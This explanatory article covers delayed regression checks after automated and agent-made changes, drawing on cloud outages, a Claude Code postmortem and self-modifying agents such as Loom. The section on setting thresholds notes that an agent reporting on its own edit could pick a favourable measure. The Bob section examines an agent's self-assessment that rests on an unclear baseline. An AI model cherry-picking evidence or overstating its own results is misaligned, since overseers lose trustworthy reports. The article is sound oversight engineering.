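# Delayed checks after automated changes: looking for regressions hours after a system modifies itself

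## What a delayed check is and when it runs

A delayed check is a test of a live system that runs a set time after a change to that system takes effect, usually hours or days later. It is meant to find damage that earlier tests missed. Software companies have long monitored their systems after a release. The practice matters more now that AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling tools and running code) change live systems, sometimes including themselves, before any person has read the change.

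Suppose a small online shop runs a price service, a program that fetches a product's price from a database each time a customer opens a page. Putting a changed version of that program into real use is a *deployment*. The change is an *automated change* if a coding agent writes the new version and it goes live without a person reviewing it first. A *self-modification* is a change an agent makes to its own code, rules, memory, tools or prompt (the standing instructions it reads before a task).

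A *regression* occurs when something that worked before a change works worse, or not at all, after it. The glossary of ISTQB (2018), a certification body for software testers, defines it as a degradation in quality "due to a change", so wrong prices caused by a database failure are a fault but not a regression. To recognise a regression, the shop needs a *baseline*, a record of how the system behaved before the change, such as 200 price lookups from the previous day that all matched the database. The *observation window* is the period after the change from which the delayed check takes its evidence, such as the last hour before the check. A *rollback* restores the version that ran before the change.

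In a *canary release*, the new version first gets a small share of the traffic, and engineers compare it with the old one. The shop might run it on one server out of ten. Google's *Canarying Releases* uses "canary" for the part of the service that receives the change and "control" for the rest.

### One change from proposal to monitoring

Suppose the shop's agent changes the price service to make it faster. The new version keeps each price in memory after the first lookup and never queries the database for that product again. The agent didn't account for the price update the shop runs every evening at 18:00.

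| Time | Step | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | Proposal | What should change, and why? | Faster price lookups |
| 09:52 | Tests | Does the new version handle the cases that someone wrote down? | Pass: each test looks up a price once |
| 09:55 | Merge into the main copy of the code | Should this become the official version? | Yes, since the tests passed |
| 10:00 | Deployment to one server | Can the new version go into real use? | Yes |
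| 10:01 | Health check | Does it start and respond? | Pass |
| 10:01–10:30 | Canary comparison | Does it do worse than the old version under the same conditions? | Pass: it is faster, and all ten servers get it |
| 22:00 | Delayed check | After hours of real use, does the system still do what it did before? | Fail: 40 of 200 prices are out of date |
| Throughout | Continuous monitoring | Is anything going wrong now, whatever the cause? | No alarm: quick responses, no errors |

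Amazon's pipelines follow much the same order, according to comments its cloud division sent to the US standards institute NIST (AWS, 2021), which reprint an article by its engineer Clare Liguori. A colleague must approve each change before it is merged, and no one needs to review it after that. An automated change lacks even this step. The pipeline then runs unit tests, which simulate the other services the program depends on, and integration tests, which call real ones. In production, the new code goes first to "one box", a single machine or container that typically takes at most ten percent of requests. If an alarm on errors, response times or processor load goes off, the deployment system automatically rolls the change back.

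The pipeline then waits for a fixed period, which engineers call "bake time" or a "soak period". In a typical AWS pipeline, the wait is at least an hour once the new code runs on one box, at least 12 hours once it has reached the first group of regions, and at least two to four hours for every later group, so a change takes four or five business days to reach the whole world. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* also gives bake times in hours and days rather than minutes. Canary comparisons can be much shorter. AWS's *Amazon ECS canary deployments*, a manual for one of its hosting services, gives 10 to 30 minutes as the typical evaluation period. Half an hour in the morning is long enough to find a server that crashes, but in the shop it ended more than seven hours before the first price changed.

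A longer bake time would not have helped the shop either if the pipeline had watched only the usual alarms. The service returned wrong prices promptly and without an error, so error rates and response times looked normal all evening. The delayed check found the fault because it compared prices with the database, which no alarm did. The check was also tied to one change, so the shop knew which version to suspect and which to restore. Monitoring, however, runs continuously and picks up faults that no recent change caused.

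### Three kinds of automated change

The most familiar kind of automated change is code that an agent merges. It passes through a repository, a build and usually a test suite, and it leaves a diff, the line-by-line record of what changed. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen report that AI writes a growing share of the code at CloudKitchens. They had not yet seen quality fall, which they credited to careful human inspection. If AI's share keeps growing, they expect companies to want something lighter than inspection. Over 80 percent of CloudKitchens' service releases already go through a canary.

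Changing a setting or prompt leaves the code unchanged. A setting such as a rate limit or a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off) can change while the program runs, so there may be no build and none of the tests that a build would start. These changes are no less risky than code changes. In Google's experience, pushes of new programs or new configuration trigger a majority of incidents. AWS sends feature flags through their own pipeline, with the same automatic rollback as code, because a bad flag can hurt customers just as bad code can. Prompt changes deserve the same caution. An automated optimiser might shorten a support assistant's instructions to save money, and the assistant would still answer every test question while more customers had to write in a second time.

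The remaining kind is an agent's edit to its own rules or program. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, list stored memories, revised operating instructions and reusable procedures as ways an agent can alter its own future behaviour. In their system, the agent examines a failure and writes a rule meant to prevent the next one. The rule is stored in a workspace outside the model, and its text reaches the model only when the agent looks it up. A rule could therefore be in force for days without affecting anything, so a check timed only by the hours since the edit could run before the agent had used the rule.

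Companies already offer such agents as products. Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent* is a self-improving coding harness (the software around a language model that supplies its prompt, tools and memory). The company criticizes existing designs because their prompts, skills and memory never adapt to what the agent learns. But adaptation can hurt as well as help. *VERSE* (2026) tested a program that edits agents' harnesses and found that the edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134.

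The kinds of change overlap, since an agent can merge code into its own program. Self-modification differs from the others because the changed system writes the next change and, in some designs, does part of the checking.

### An agent that edited its own source code

*It Rewrote Itself* (lispmeister, 2026) documents one such edit to Loom, a coding agent that works on its own code in numbered attempts called generations. On 17 March 2026, in generation 72, one agent inside an isolated container made two of Loom's private helper functions public so that tests could reach them, and wrote a 63-line test file. A second agent outside the container fetched the result and ran two checks on it.

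The second agent first ran the test suite. 236 tests passed and none failed, with 607 assertions (single comparisons of an actual with an expected result). It then sent the diff to a language model and asked whether the change did what the task required and whether it introduced bugs, vulnerabilities or regressions. The model approved the change with high confidence, and the second agent promoted it (merged it into the main version). The cycle took 56 seconds, and no person edited a file. Sixteen earlier autonomous generations had ended without a promotion.

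The tests showed that the code gave the expected results in the cases someone had written down. One day earlier, when the suite held 90 tests and was still the only check, lispmeister (2026) had called this verification too shallow in *First Light*, because an agent that rewrote its own main loop could introduce a subtle regression, pass every test and get promoted. The language-model review judged the diff as text, without running any code. Its known error was rejecting a valid change, generation 58, because of irrelevant clutter in the diff.

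Neither check could show how the changed agent would perform on its next fifty tasks, because all the evidence came from before the promotion. Loom's pipeline had passed 142 tests and completed 17 generations of trivial tasks when lispmeister set it to work autonomously, and six bugs then appeared that no unit test had caught. In one, an agent saw that a job was "done" and tried to open the result before another process had finished copying it. A fault like this depends on the timing of two live processes, so a reviewer can't see it by reading a diff that touches neither of them.

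A delayed check would probably have found nothing wrong with generation 72, because lispmeister had picked the task for its safety and the two functions behaved as before. But a riskier edit would have gone through the same two checks, and the loop had run successfully only once. *Research Notes*, lispmeister's list of posts up to 15 April 2026, has no entry on how the changed agent did afterwards. The next post, *CAMBRIAN* (lispmeister, 2026), proposes a different design, partly because lispmeister worried that after fifty such patches nobody would understand why the code works.

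Other self-modifying systems rely on similar gates. *ModularRSI* (2026) keeps an edit to a harness only after a static check of the program, an agent's review of the diff and a run on two randomly chosen tasks. The run is meant to catch crashes and breaches of the expected procedure, and two tasks are too few to catch much else. If an edit lowered an agent's success rate from 90 to 80 percent, the agent would still complete both tasks 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), compared with 81 percent before.

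### Why wait, and what waiting costs

Some faults appear only after time passes, traffic arrives or state accumulates. In the shop, the fault did not appear until the evening price update. AWS calls such effects "slow burning", and many of its teams avoid deploying on Fridays or late in the afternoon because some problems surface only hours later, when the engineers have gone home.

The traffic a new version has handled matters as well as the time since deployment. Google points out that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a deployment at a quiet hour may look fine until the next busy one. Microsoft wants bake times long enough for users in different regions and with different tasks to have used the new version normally. For the same reason, the AWS pipelines can require a minimum number of events as well as hours, such as 100 requests to a particular function.

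Loom provides a small example of accumulated state. Every run added the same line to a file that lists what the version-control system should ignore. This was harmless and easy to overlook after one run, but after fifty runs the file had fifty identical lines. The stray edit also appeared in every diff and contributed to the mistaken rejection of generation 58.

A fault goes on doing harm until the check runs and somebody acts on the result. A canary limits that harm by exposing only part of the traffic to the new version. In Google's worked example, a new version fails 20 percent of its requests but serves only 5 percent of the traffic, so 1 percent of all requests fail. A delayed check usually runs after the new version has taken over all the traffic, when the harm is no longer limited in this way. If the shop takes 500 orders an hour and one in five is for a product whose price has changed,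 it sells 400 items at the wrong price between 18:00 and 22:00. Rolling back at 22:00 corrects later orders but not those 400. A check at 19:00 would have limited the number to 100, but one at 17:00 would have passed because every stored price was still right.

The shop could instead have run the new version as a canary on one server until 22:00, which would have cut the wrong orders to about 40. But Google advises running only one canary at a time, so a team that deploys 20 times a day cannot hold each version back for long. At twelve hours per canary, an agent that can finish a change in 56 seconds could release only two changes a day. To go faster, a team has to release each change fully and check it later, when no server runs the old version. It then has to compare the evening's figures with the morning's. Google calls such before-and-after comparisons risky because the time of day can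 change the figures as much as the new code does.

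## Choosing the delay: which faults show in minutes, hours or weeks

If the shop's agent had deployed its change at 17:30 instead of 10:00, the evening price update would have exposed the fault after half an hour instead of eight hours. To choose a delay, an engineer therefore needs to know what must happen before a fault has any effect, and when that will next happen.

### Faults sorted by their trigger

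A *latent fault* is a deployed defect that has no effect until a later condition triggers it. The condition may be a time of day, a number of requests, an unusual input or another change. The times in this table are rough, and a team should replace them with figures for its own system.

| Fault | Trigger | Likely time to appear | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on start | The new version starts | Seconds to minutes | Health check |
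| Crash in background work | A clean-up task runs after the new version has reported success | Seconds to minutes | Health check repeated once the task has finished |
| Failure under load | The daily peak, or a sudden surge | Up to a day for the peak; a surge can come at any time | Time per request, compared with the same hour before the change |
| Cache that is out of date | The original data changes | Minutes to a day | Comparison of answers with the original data |
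| Expired credential | Its validity ends | Hours to months | Test after the expiry, or with a credential that lasts minutes |
| Memory leak | Enough requests to fill the memory | Hours to weeks | Trend in memory use |
| Fault in a nightly job | The clock | Up to 24 hours | Comparison of the job's output with the previous night's |
| Fault in a resumed session | A user comes back after a pause | An hour or more | Scripted session with a pause in it |
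| Fault with a rare input or machine | The input arrives, or the change reaches the machine | Hours to weeks | Replay of stored unusual cases; errors counted by machine type |
| Fault in code that has not yet run | Another change or event calls the code | Days to months, with no upper limit | Test that forces the code to run |
| Loss of quality | None: it begins with the first request | Days to weeks before anyone is sure of it | Broad set of recorded tasks, run on the old and the new version |

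Some faults can be measured long before they do harm. Suppose the new price service has 4,000 megabytes of free memory and fails to release 20 megabytes an hour. It will crash after 200 hours, or just over eight days. After six hours it has lost 120 megabytes, or 3 percent, and still answers every request. A check that only requests a price will pass, but one that plots memory use will show a steady climb. The service also stores each price it looks up, so the engineer has to allow for some harmless growth. Unlike a leak, that growth stops once the service has stored a price for every product.

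If the new version fails to renew a database password that is valid for 24 hours, every lookup works until the password expires, and then they all fail without warning. The engineer can check after 25 hours, or use a five-minute password on a test server and have the answer in ten minutes.

How soon a fault shows under load depends partly on when the team deploys. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an outage of its hosted AI models in Sweden on 29 September 2026. At 09:38 UTC, Microsoft began deploying a new version of an internal service, and the deployment cleared the service's caches during the region's peak hours. Because of two defects in how the service read its caches, most lookups then went straight to a backend. By 10:00, the backend was receiving about 20 times its normal traffic, and customers saw errors from 10:03. If Microsoft had deployed at a quiet hour, the caches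 might have refilled before anyone noticed the defects.

An outage the following evening developed more slowly. An earlier change had made a shared networking service take longer to handle each configuration request. The service kept up with requests until a temporary ban on operating-system updates expired and many gateways restarted within a short time. Management operations then failed intermittently across 33 regions for almost six hours, until Microsoft rolled the earlier change back. Before the restarts, a delayed check that counted failures would probably have found none, but one that compared the time per request with the baseline could have found the slowdown if it was large enough to stand out.

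Engineers can estimate how often a rare input will arrive. If one order in 10,000 contains an address that the new code cannot read, a shop with 500 orders an hour will receive one every 20 hours on average, and an engineer would have to wait several times that long to be fairly sure of seeing one. A *replay*, which reruns recorded cases on the changed system, avoids the wait if somebody has kept a few such addresses.

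Loss of quality takes time to notice. A support assistant may give slightly worse answers as soon as its prompt changes, but no single answer is plainly wrong, so people need to see many before they agree that something has changed. Quality can also slip a little with each of many changes, none of which fails a check by itself.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem of 23 April 2026, describes three changes that made the company's coding agent worse for some users and stayed in place for 34, 15 and 4 days. Anthropic's developers made these changes, so they were not self-modifications. They also received more scrutiny than an automated change gets. The caching change, which contained a bug, had passed several human and automated code reviews.

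On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and the company considered this a good tradeoff. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored the old default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

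A check six hours after this change would have shown the same slight drop in the quality tests that Anthropic already knew about and had accepted in advance. Counting how many users switched back to high effort would have been misleading, because most never did. A better test would have been to give some users high effort and others medium for several days, then ask both groups how well their tasks had turned out. That would have taken longer than six hours but far less than 34 days.

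The caching change of 26 March was an ordinary programming error with an unusual trigger. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with each new request, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic caches recent requests to make follow-up requests cheaper, and deletes them after a period of inactivity. If a user came back after more than an hour, the cached copy was gone, so sending the whole history again was expensive. The developers therefore decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the session resumed, and then go back to sending the full history.

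The program dropped earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block, but only if the session had been idle for at least an hour. Claude Code became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use all missed the bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It released the fix on 10 April.

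A six-hour delay would have been long enough to catch this bug, but only if the test included the pause. The test would start a task, wait 61 minutes, continue for five more turns and count the blocks of reasoning in each request. After the pause, the count should grow again, but with the bug it stays at one. A test that used only fresh sessions would have passed even after six weeks.

An experiment that ran only on Anthropic's internal servers also made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. A check on live traffic might have avoided that difficulty. Each faulty request also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A rise in cache misses among resumed sessions could have been visible on the first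 afternoon.

In the prompt change of 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. It wanted to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

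Delaying the check would not have helped with this change, because the instruction affected every session from the first request. The evaluations that had passed for weeks would have passed again six hours after release. The broader evaluation could have found the drop that same day or before release. Live results from before and after 16 April would have been hard to compare for Opus 4.7, because the model and the prompt were released on the same day. Opus 4.6 also received the new prompt, so results from its users would have given a clearer comparison.

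The changes were also hard to tell apart. The lower effort setting and the caching bug were both live from 26 March to 7 April, and they affected different groups of users. The decline looked broad and inconsistent, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish it from normal variation in feedback. It credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with identifying the problems.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first. The postmortem does not confirm everything in her audit, though the symptoms match. The ratio of reading to editing is easy to compute from a few hours of logs, without judging whether an answer was good.

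Anthropic promised soak periods, a broader set of evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might trade away intelligence, but did not say how long the soak periods would last. It also promised to evaluate each model for every change to the system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the exact public build. The broader evaluations are the most relevant to the prompt change. A soak period would have helped with the caching bug only if someone was measuring resumed sessions during it.

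### A crash after the health checks, and a fault that lay unused for two weeks

Two large outages in 2025 show how much a delay's effectiveness can vary. Microsoft uses the Azure Front Door network to deliver its own and its customers' websites from more than 200 locations around the world. On 29 October, the network failed worldwide for nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ (2025).

*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how a customer's settings change reaches the servers. One part of the system translates the change into configuration data, and a pipeline carries the data to every site in stages, starting each stage only if errors and response times stayed within limits in the previous one. At each server, a master process loads the new configuration and passes it to the worker processes that handle traffic, and the server reports success. The master process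 then deletes the old configuration in the background.

That day, a series of changes across two versions of the translating software had produced incompatible data. The data loaded without trouble, so every health check passed. The pipeline deployed the configuration to all sites and saved it as the "last known good" copy, which an automatic rollback would restore. Then the background deletion ran into a bug in how the software counted references to old data, and the master processes crashed. Each crash stopped all traffic handling on that server. Reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch took about four and a half hours.

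A check six hours later would have found a network that was already down. A much shorter pause after the first stage, long enough for the deletion to finish, could have confined the crash to a few sites. Microsoft made the deletion part of the loading step, so that a server reports success only after the deletion finishes, and says that this kind of fault now shows within ten seconds at each stage. It also added stages and lengthened the bake time between them, which raised the time for a worldwide change from 5–10 minutes to about 45. The "last known good" copy was itself faulty, which suggests that a pipeline should give a version that label only after the delayed check has passed.

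Microsoft already used longer delays for other changes to the same network. Daily updates to its security data bake for more than 12 hours, and new versions of the service's own software take two to three weeks to roll out everywhere. Customer settings went out in minutes because customers of such networks expect that. Tiwari and colleagues concede that even the rollout of two to three weeks can leave a bug in place until some combination of traffic and configuration triggers it.

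Google Cloud had such a bug in Service Control, the system that checks requests to Google's services against policies and quotas. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature for further quota checks, according to the incident report quoted in TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025). The new code went out region by region without causing problems. According to a passage of the report reproduced by Willison (2025), the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

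On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. The database copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use data that did not exist, and crashed. It crashed again each time it restarted. The crashes affected Gmail, Google Drive and other companies' services, including Spotify.

The fault appeared fourteen days after the feature was added, so a delayed check after six hours, a day or a week would have missed it, as would any bake time shorter than two weeks. A check timed from the policy change would not have helped either, because that change spread everywhere within seconds. According to Google's report, as Ventrata (2025) reproduces it, the code had neither proper error handling nor a feature flag. Google would have used a flag to turn the code on region by region, starting with internal projects,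 and believes it would have exposed the fault in staging, the test environment before production.

A delayed check can still help with unused code if it records which parts of a change have run. Six hours after the deployment, this record would have shown that the new quota code had not run. A team that sees this can send a made-up policy with blank fields to a test copy of the service. At the least, the team should mark the result as "not tested" rather than "passed".

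### Short and long windows in one system

Gandalf, a monitoring system for deployments in Microsoft's cloud, uses short and long observation windows together. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports the system's results from 2018, when it had to handle more than 300 deployments a day. About 45 percent of server clusters received several deployments in one day, so the system had to notice faults and also work out which deployment had caused them.

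A fast layer looks at faults from one hour before to one hour after each deployment on each machine. It runs every five minutes and reaches a decision about five minutes after the data arrive. Most catastrophic faults in Azure appear within an hour after deployment, according to Li and colleagues. A slow layer runs every hour over a 30-day window, uses heavier calculations and takes about three hours to decide. The deployment moves through its stages without waiting for the 30 days to pass, and the slow layer can stop it at any point.

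To find the responsible deployment, Gandalf counts how often a fault occurred within 1 hour, 24 hours and 72 hours of it, and in the whole time since. It also counts how often the same fault occurred in the 72 hours before the deployment, which is evidence that the deployment was innocent. With *P* for the count in one of the four windows and *B* for the count beforehand, each window contributes

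weight × log((*P* − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1))

to a score. The weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, from the shortest window to the longest. Suppose a fault never occurred before a deployment and occurred 20 times after it. If all 20 came in the first hour, they count in all four windows, with a combined weight of 15. If they all came between the 25th and the 72nd hour, they count only in the two longest windows, with a combined weight of 3. The late faults score a fifth as much, but they still score.

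One late fault came from an update to a network agent, a small program on each server. In an early test region, operating systems crashed between 24 and 72 hours after the update was deployed. It had installed new drivers, but its script had skipped the matching firmware on one hardware revision. Gandalf traced the crashes to the agent even though other updates were under way on the same clusters. A single check after six hours would have missed them. In another case, faults appeared so slowly that Gandalf took more than 32 hours to detect the problem. Li and colleagues explain that particular workloads usually trigger such faults, such as a customer opening a certain directory.

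Between January and November 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the machines that run customers' programs. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, was 92.4 percent. Of the deployments it stopped, 99.2 percent had not yet reached full production. The paper reports that its recall, the share of real faults that raise an alarm, was 100 percent. That figure counts only high-impact outages, so Gandalf could have missed a bad deployment with small effects without lowering it.

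For the services that manage those machines, the paper reports a precision of 94.9 percent and a recall of 99.8 percent over more than 1,200 regional deployments. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, of which 2 were false, and missed 2 real faults. By the usual definition, recall is therefore 37 out of 39, or 94.9 percent. The published 99.8 percent fits the share of all deployments without a miss (1,198 out of 1,200), which is a much easier standard to meet. One miss came from incomplete logs, and the other from a component that reported only generic timeouts.

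The exact window lengths mattered little. Li and colleagues tried six combinations, such as 1, 12 and 72 hours or 24, 36 and 72 hours. Recall stayed the same, and precision fell only when the two shorter windows became too long. But every combination included the 72-hour window, so the experiment does not show what Gandalf would have missed without it.

A long window does not always help identify the change that caused a fault. In one case, a faulty agent update deleted an important folder, with no immediate effect. A customer later updated a guest operating system, which tried to use the folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update. Gandalf also depends on signals such as crashes, restarts and failed requests. The shop's wrong prices would have produced none of these, however long the window.

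### Why Amazon waits 1, 12 and then 2 to 4 hours

Amazon's longest bake time, 12 hours, comes after the first group of regions, and later groups wait much less. According to AWS, a fault that surfaces late does the most damage if the pipeline has already carried it to many regions. The pipeline therefore waits longest while a fault can hurt few customers, and speeds up as confidence in the change grows.

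The order of the regions serves the same purpose. The first group is a region with few requests, which limits the harm. The second is a region with many requests, where customers are very likely to use all the new code. Faults that need heavy traffic are unlikely to appear in a quiet region, however long the pipeline waits.

AWS says its default waiting times are conservative because engineers do not watch most deployments. Larger and more critical services wait longer. A team may shorten the wait for an urgent security fix, but its most senior engineers must then review the change, and people watch the deployment as it happens. An automated change has had neither that review nor anyone watching it, which by Amazon's reasoning is an argument for a longer wait.

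Twelve hours do not cover every trigger in the table. A change that reaches the first region at 09:00 bakes until 21:00, which covers the working day's peak but not a job that runs at 02:00. However, the whole rollout takes four or five business days, and the pipeline checks the team's alarms before each new stage. If the job sets off an alarm that is still active at the next check, the change goes no further. Most rollouts finish without a monthly job running.

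Long waits need not stop all other work. When one set of changes leaves the first step of the rollout, the next set enters it, so several sets move through the regions at once. This helps a company with many regions more than one with ten servers in one place.

### Setting the delay

A check can find a fault only after the fault has had a measurable effect. A single check must therefore wait for the slowest fault worth catching, and faster faults continue to do harm until it runs. When some faults take much longer to show than others, the remedy is to run several checks at different delays.

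Suppose the shop deploys a change at 10:00, and the team worries about the evening price update and a database password that expires after 24 hours. One check at 11:00 the next day would cover both. But if the update sets wrong prices at 18:00 and the shop sells 100 items an hour day and night, it will have sold 1,700 items at the wrong price by then. An additional check at 19:00 cuts that to 100. A health check at 10:01 and a look at error rates at 10:30 take almost no effort and cover crashes. The check at 11:00 the next day then only has to cover the password, the night's jobs and the trend in memory use.

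Whether a slow fault is worth its own check depends on how much harm it could do and whether the check could still help identify the cause. Suppose the shop sends invoices once a month and its agents deploy 20 changes a day. A check after the next invoice run could come 600 changes later and would be unlikely to identify the faulty one. It is better to trigger the fault early by running the invoice job on a copy of the data on the day of the change. The same applies to any fault whose trigger has no set date, such as the one in the unused code at Google.

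An agent may not look up a stored rule for days, so the delay for this kind of self-modification should start at the rule's first use rather than at the edit. The check should also require a minimum number of uses, as Amazon's pipelines require a minimum number of requests. If the rule covers a rare situation, someone can give the agent a task in which the rule applies.

The observation window needs as much care as the delay. Between 10:00 and 19:00, the shop takes 4,500 orders, 100 of them with the wrong price. The error rate is 2.2 percent over the whole period, which might not trigger a lenient alarm, but 20 percent in the hour after the price update. When a check is triggered by a known change, it should use data from after that change.

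## Setting up the check before the change ships

After choosing a delay, an engineer still has to decide what the check will measure and which result will count as a failure. The engineer should write these decisions down before the change takes effect.

Another of the shop's agents orders stock from a supplier over the internet. When a request fails, its stored rule is to wait one second and retry once. After examining a week of failures, the agent rewrites the rule to allow four retries, after waits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. No person reviews the change.

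### A sample record

In the record below, a "lasting failure" is a request that still fails after the last retry.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | Retry rule 42, in force from Tuesday 10:00; replaces rule 41 |
| Reason for the change | 280 of last week's 14,000 requests were lasting failures |
| Expected result | At most 10 lasting failures in 2,000 requests (one day) |
| Must not get worse | Each order reaches the supplier once; time per task |
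| Baseline | Previous seven days: 40 lasting failures a day, no duplicate orders, median task time 40 seconds |
| Check times | 6 and 24 hours after the agent first uses the rule |
| Minimum evidence | 20 retried requests at 6 hours, 80 at 24 hours; otherwise "not tested" |
| Alarm threshold | Any duplicate order; at 24 hours also more than 60 lasting failures in 2,000 requests, or a median task time above 50 seconds |
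| Rollback target | Rule 41, which passed its own delayed check |
| Person to tell | Engineer on duty: by phone for an alarm, by message for a pass or "not tested" |

The version comes first because the check must confirm, hours later, that the same rule is still in force. The expected result needs a number because almost any outcome could count as "fewer failures" on a day when things happen to go well.

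The behaviour that must not get worse takes the most thought, because it lies outside the problem the agent was trying to solve. Suppose the supplier's system discards a repeated order only if it arrives within five seconds of the first. The single retry under rule 41 arrived within that limit. Under rule 42, the third and fourth retries go out at least 7 and 15 seconds after the first attempt. If the supplier has accepted the order but its replies are getting lost, the shop may buy the same goods twice, even as lasting failures decrease. The check should therefore look for duplicates in the supplier's list of orders as well as in the agent's log.

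The alarm threshold is looser than the expected result. A day with 25 lasting failures would not be a regression, because the old rule had 40, but it would mean the agent's prediction was wrong, and someone should find out why. The gap between 40 and 60 allows for normal daily variation.

The rollback target should be a version that has already passed its own delayed check, as the Azure outage showed. A copy of it should be stored outside the agent's workspace, where a later edit can't overwrite it.

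Some products draw up part of this record automatically. The monitoring software company Datadog has one in preview that reads each pull request (a proposed change to the code) and writes a validation plan, which the developer can review. According to Shiban and Turbat in *Ship code safely at AI speed with Bits Release*, the product checks a bug fix by verifying that the original failure no longer occurs and then looking for regressions in related functions. Their example is an invented shop whose new chat assistant returns empty recommendations while error rates and response times look normal, as they did with the price service's wrong prices.

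### Why the threshold comes first

If the median task time after 24 hours is 54 seconds, the limit recorded above triggers an alarm. Without a recorded limit, someone who wants to keep the new rule could argue that 54 is close enough to 40, that the supplier had one slow hour which shouldn't count, or that fewer failures are worth the wait. Any of these arguments may be right, but nobody can know whether the same person would have accepted 54 seconds before the change shipped. A check will never stop a change if people can adjust the limit to fit each result.

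Choosing the measure afterwards does the same damage. If a change has no effect on ten independent measures, and each is as likely to improve as to worsen by chance, at least one will look better in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. An agent that reports on its own edit can pick out that measure as easily as a person can, so the record should be kept where the agent can't change it.

If a recorded limit turns out to be wrong, the team should keep the old figure in the record, add the new one with the reason for it, and run the check again on later data.

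### Bob's checks after 24 and 48 hours

In *Sustained Excellence*, Bob (2025), an autonomous AI agent with a blog, describes two checks it ran on its own work. On 28 November 2025 it installed five validators, programs that look for violations of rules it had drawn from earlier mistakes. One protects old journal files from deletion, and another looks for existing pull requests so that Bob doesn't repeat work.

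Bob examined more than 30 new commits (saved sets of changes) at 24 hours and another 14 at 48 hours, and found no violations or false alarms. The commits ranged from blog posts to restructured code. Bob also reported that its work had not slowed down, but gave no figure. It concluded that the validators had changed its behaviour and prevented about 6 violations in two days, saving up to two hours of debugging. It planned to continue monitoring for one to two weeks.

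The conclusion depends on a baseline of about 6 violations per 44 commits, but Bob doesn't show where this came from. It may combine two unrelated counts, since the validators found 6 violations in old files when Bob installed them, and 44 is the number of new commits. If the old rate was 6 in 44 and violations occurred independently, 44 clean commits would happen by luck only about once in 600 times. If the 6 old violations came from 440 commits, 44 clean ones would be more likely than not even if the validators had changed nothing. A baseline recorded on 28 November, with the number of commits it covered, would have shown the old rate.

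A broken validator would also have counted no violations. Bob noted at the 24-hour check that all five validators were working, but did not explain how it knew. Putting a deliberate violation in a test commit would have been a simple way to find out.

### Three ways to schedule the check

The easiest method is a timer inside the agent's session. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, a user can request a single check in plain language, such as "in 45 minutes, check whether the integration tests passed". The session still holds the conversation in which the agent made the change, so the agent can refer to its reasons and results.

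The timer fires only while Claude Code is running and idle. If the session exits, resuming it restores most timers, but not a one-time check whose time has passed. For example, a check due at 16:00 will never run if the laptop restarts at 15:00 and the user resumes the session at 17:00. A recurring check is restored, but the runs it missed are not made up, and it expires seven days after it was created. In-session timers are poorly suited to self-modification because an agent may have to restart to load its new code, which ends the session that holds the timer.

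A durable job outside the session avoids this. Claude Code offers two kinds. One is a local task in the desktop app, which starts a new session for each run as long as the app is open and the computer is awake. According to Anthropic, if runs were missed, the app later starts one catch-up run for the most recently missed time in the past seven days. A task set for 09:00 can therefore start at 23:00, when "the last hour" would mean the wrong hour, so its prompt should give the observation window in clock times.

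Cloud tasks run on Anthropic's servers, or on an organisation's own, whether or not the user's computer is on. A team can schedule one to run once at a given time. Each run normally starts a new session with a fresh copy of the code, so the prompt or the code repository has to contain the whole record.

A cloud task can also fail without looking like a failure. By default, it can reach only a limited list of internet addresses, so a request to the shop's own price service would fail unless somebody had added the address. Anthropic warns that the label "Succeeded" shows only how the session ended, and that blocked requests appear in the transcript. If the task's connection to GitHub, which stores the code, is missing or has expired, the task skips its runs and turns itself off after 72 hours. A check can also run at the wrong time, because Claude Code reads a plain schedule such as "0 16 *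 * *" as 16:00 local time in a session but as 16:00 UTC in a cloud task. In New York in summer, a cloud check meant for six hours after a 10:00 deployment would run at noon.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers a similar choice. OpenAI's *Automations* describes a "thread automation", which returns to the same conversation and keeps its context, and a standalone automation, which starts afresh each time. It recommends that the prompt for a thread automation explain what to do at each wake-up, what is worth reporting and when to stop. Automations tied to a project work only if the app is running and the project's files are on the computer. A companion OpenAI guide, also titled *Automations* (2026), advises keeping the laptop awake for all local runs. Neither guide specifies what happens to runs missed while the app was closed, so a team should test this before relying on it.

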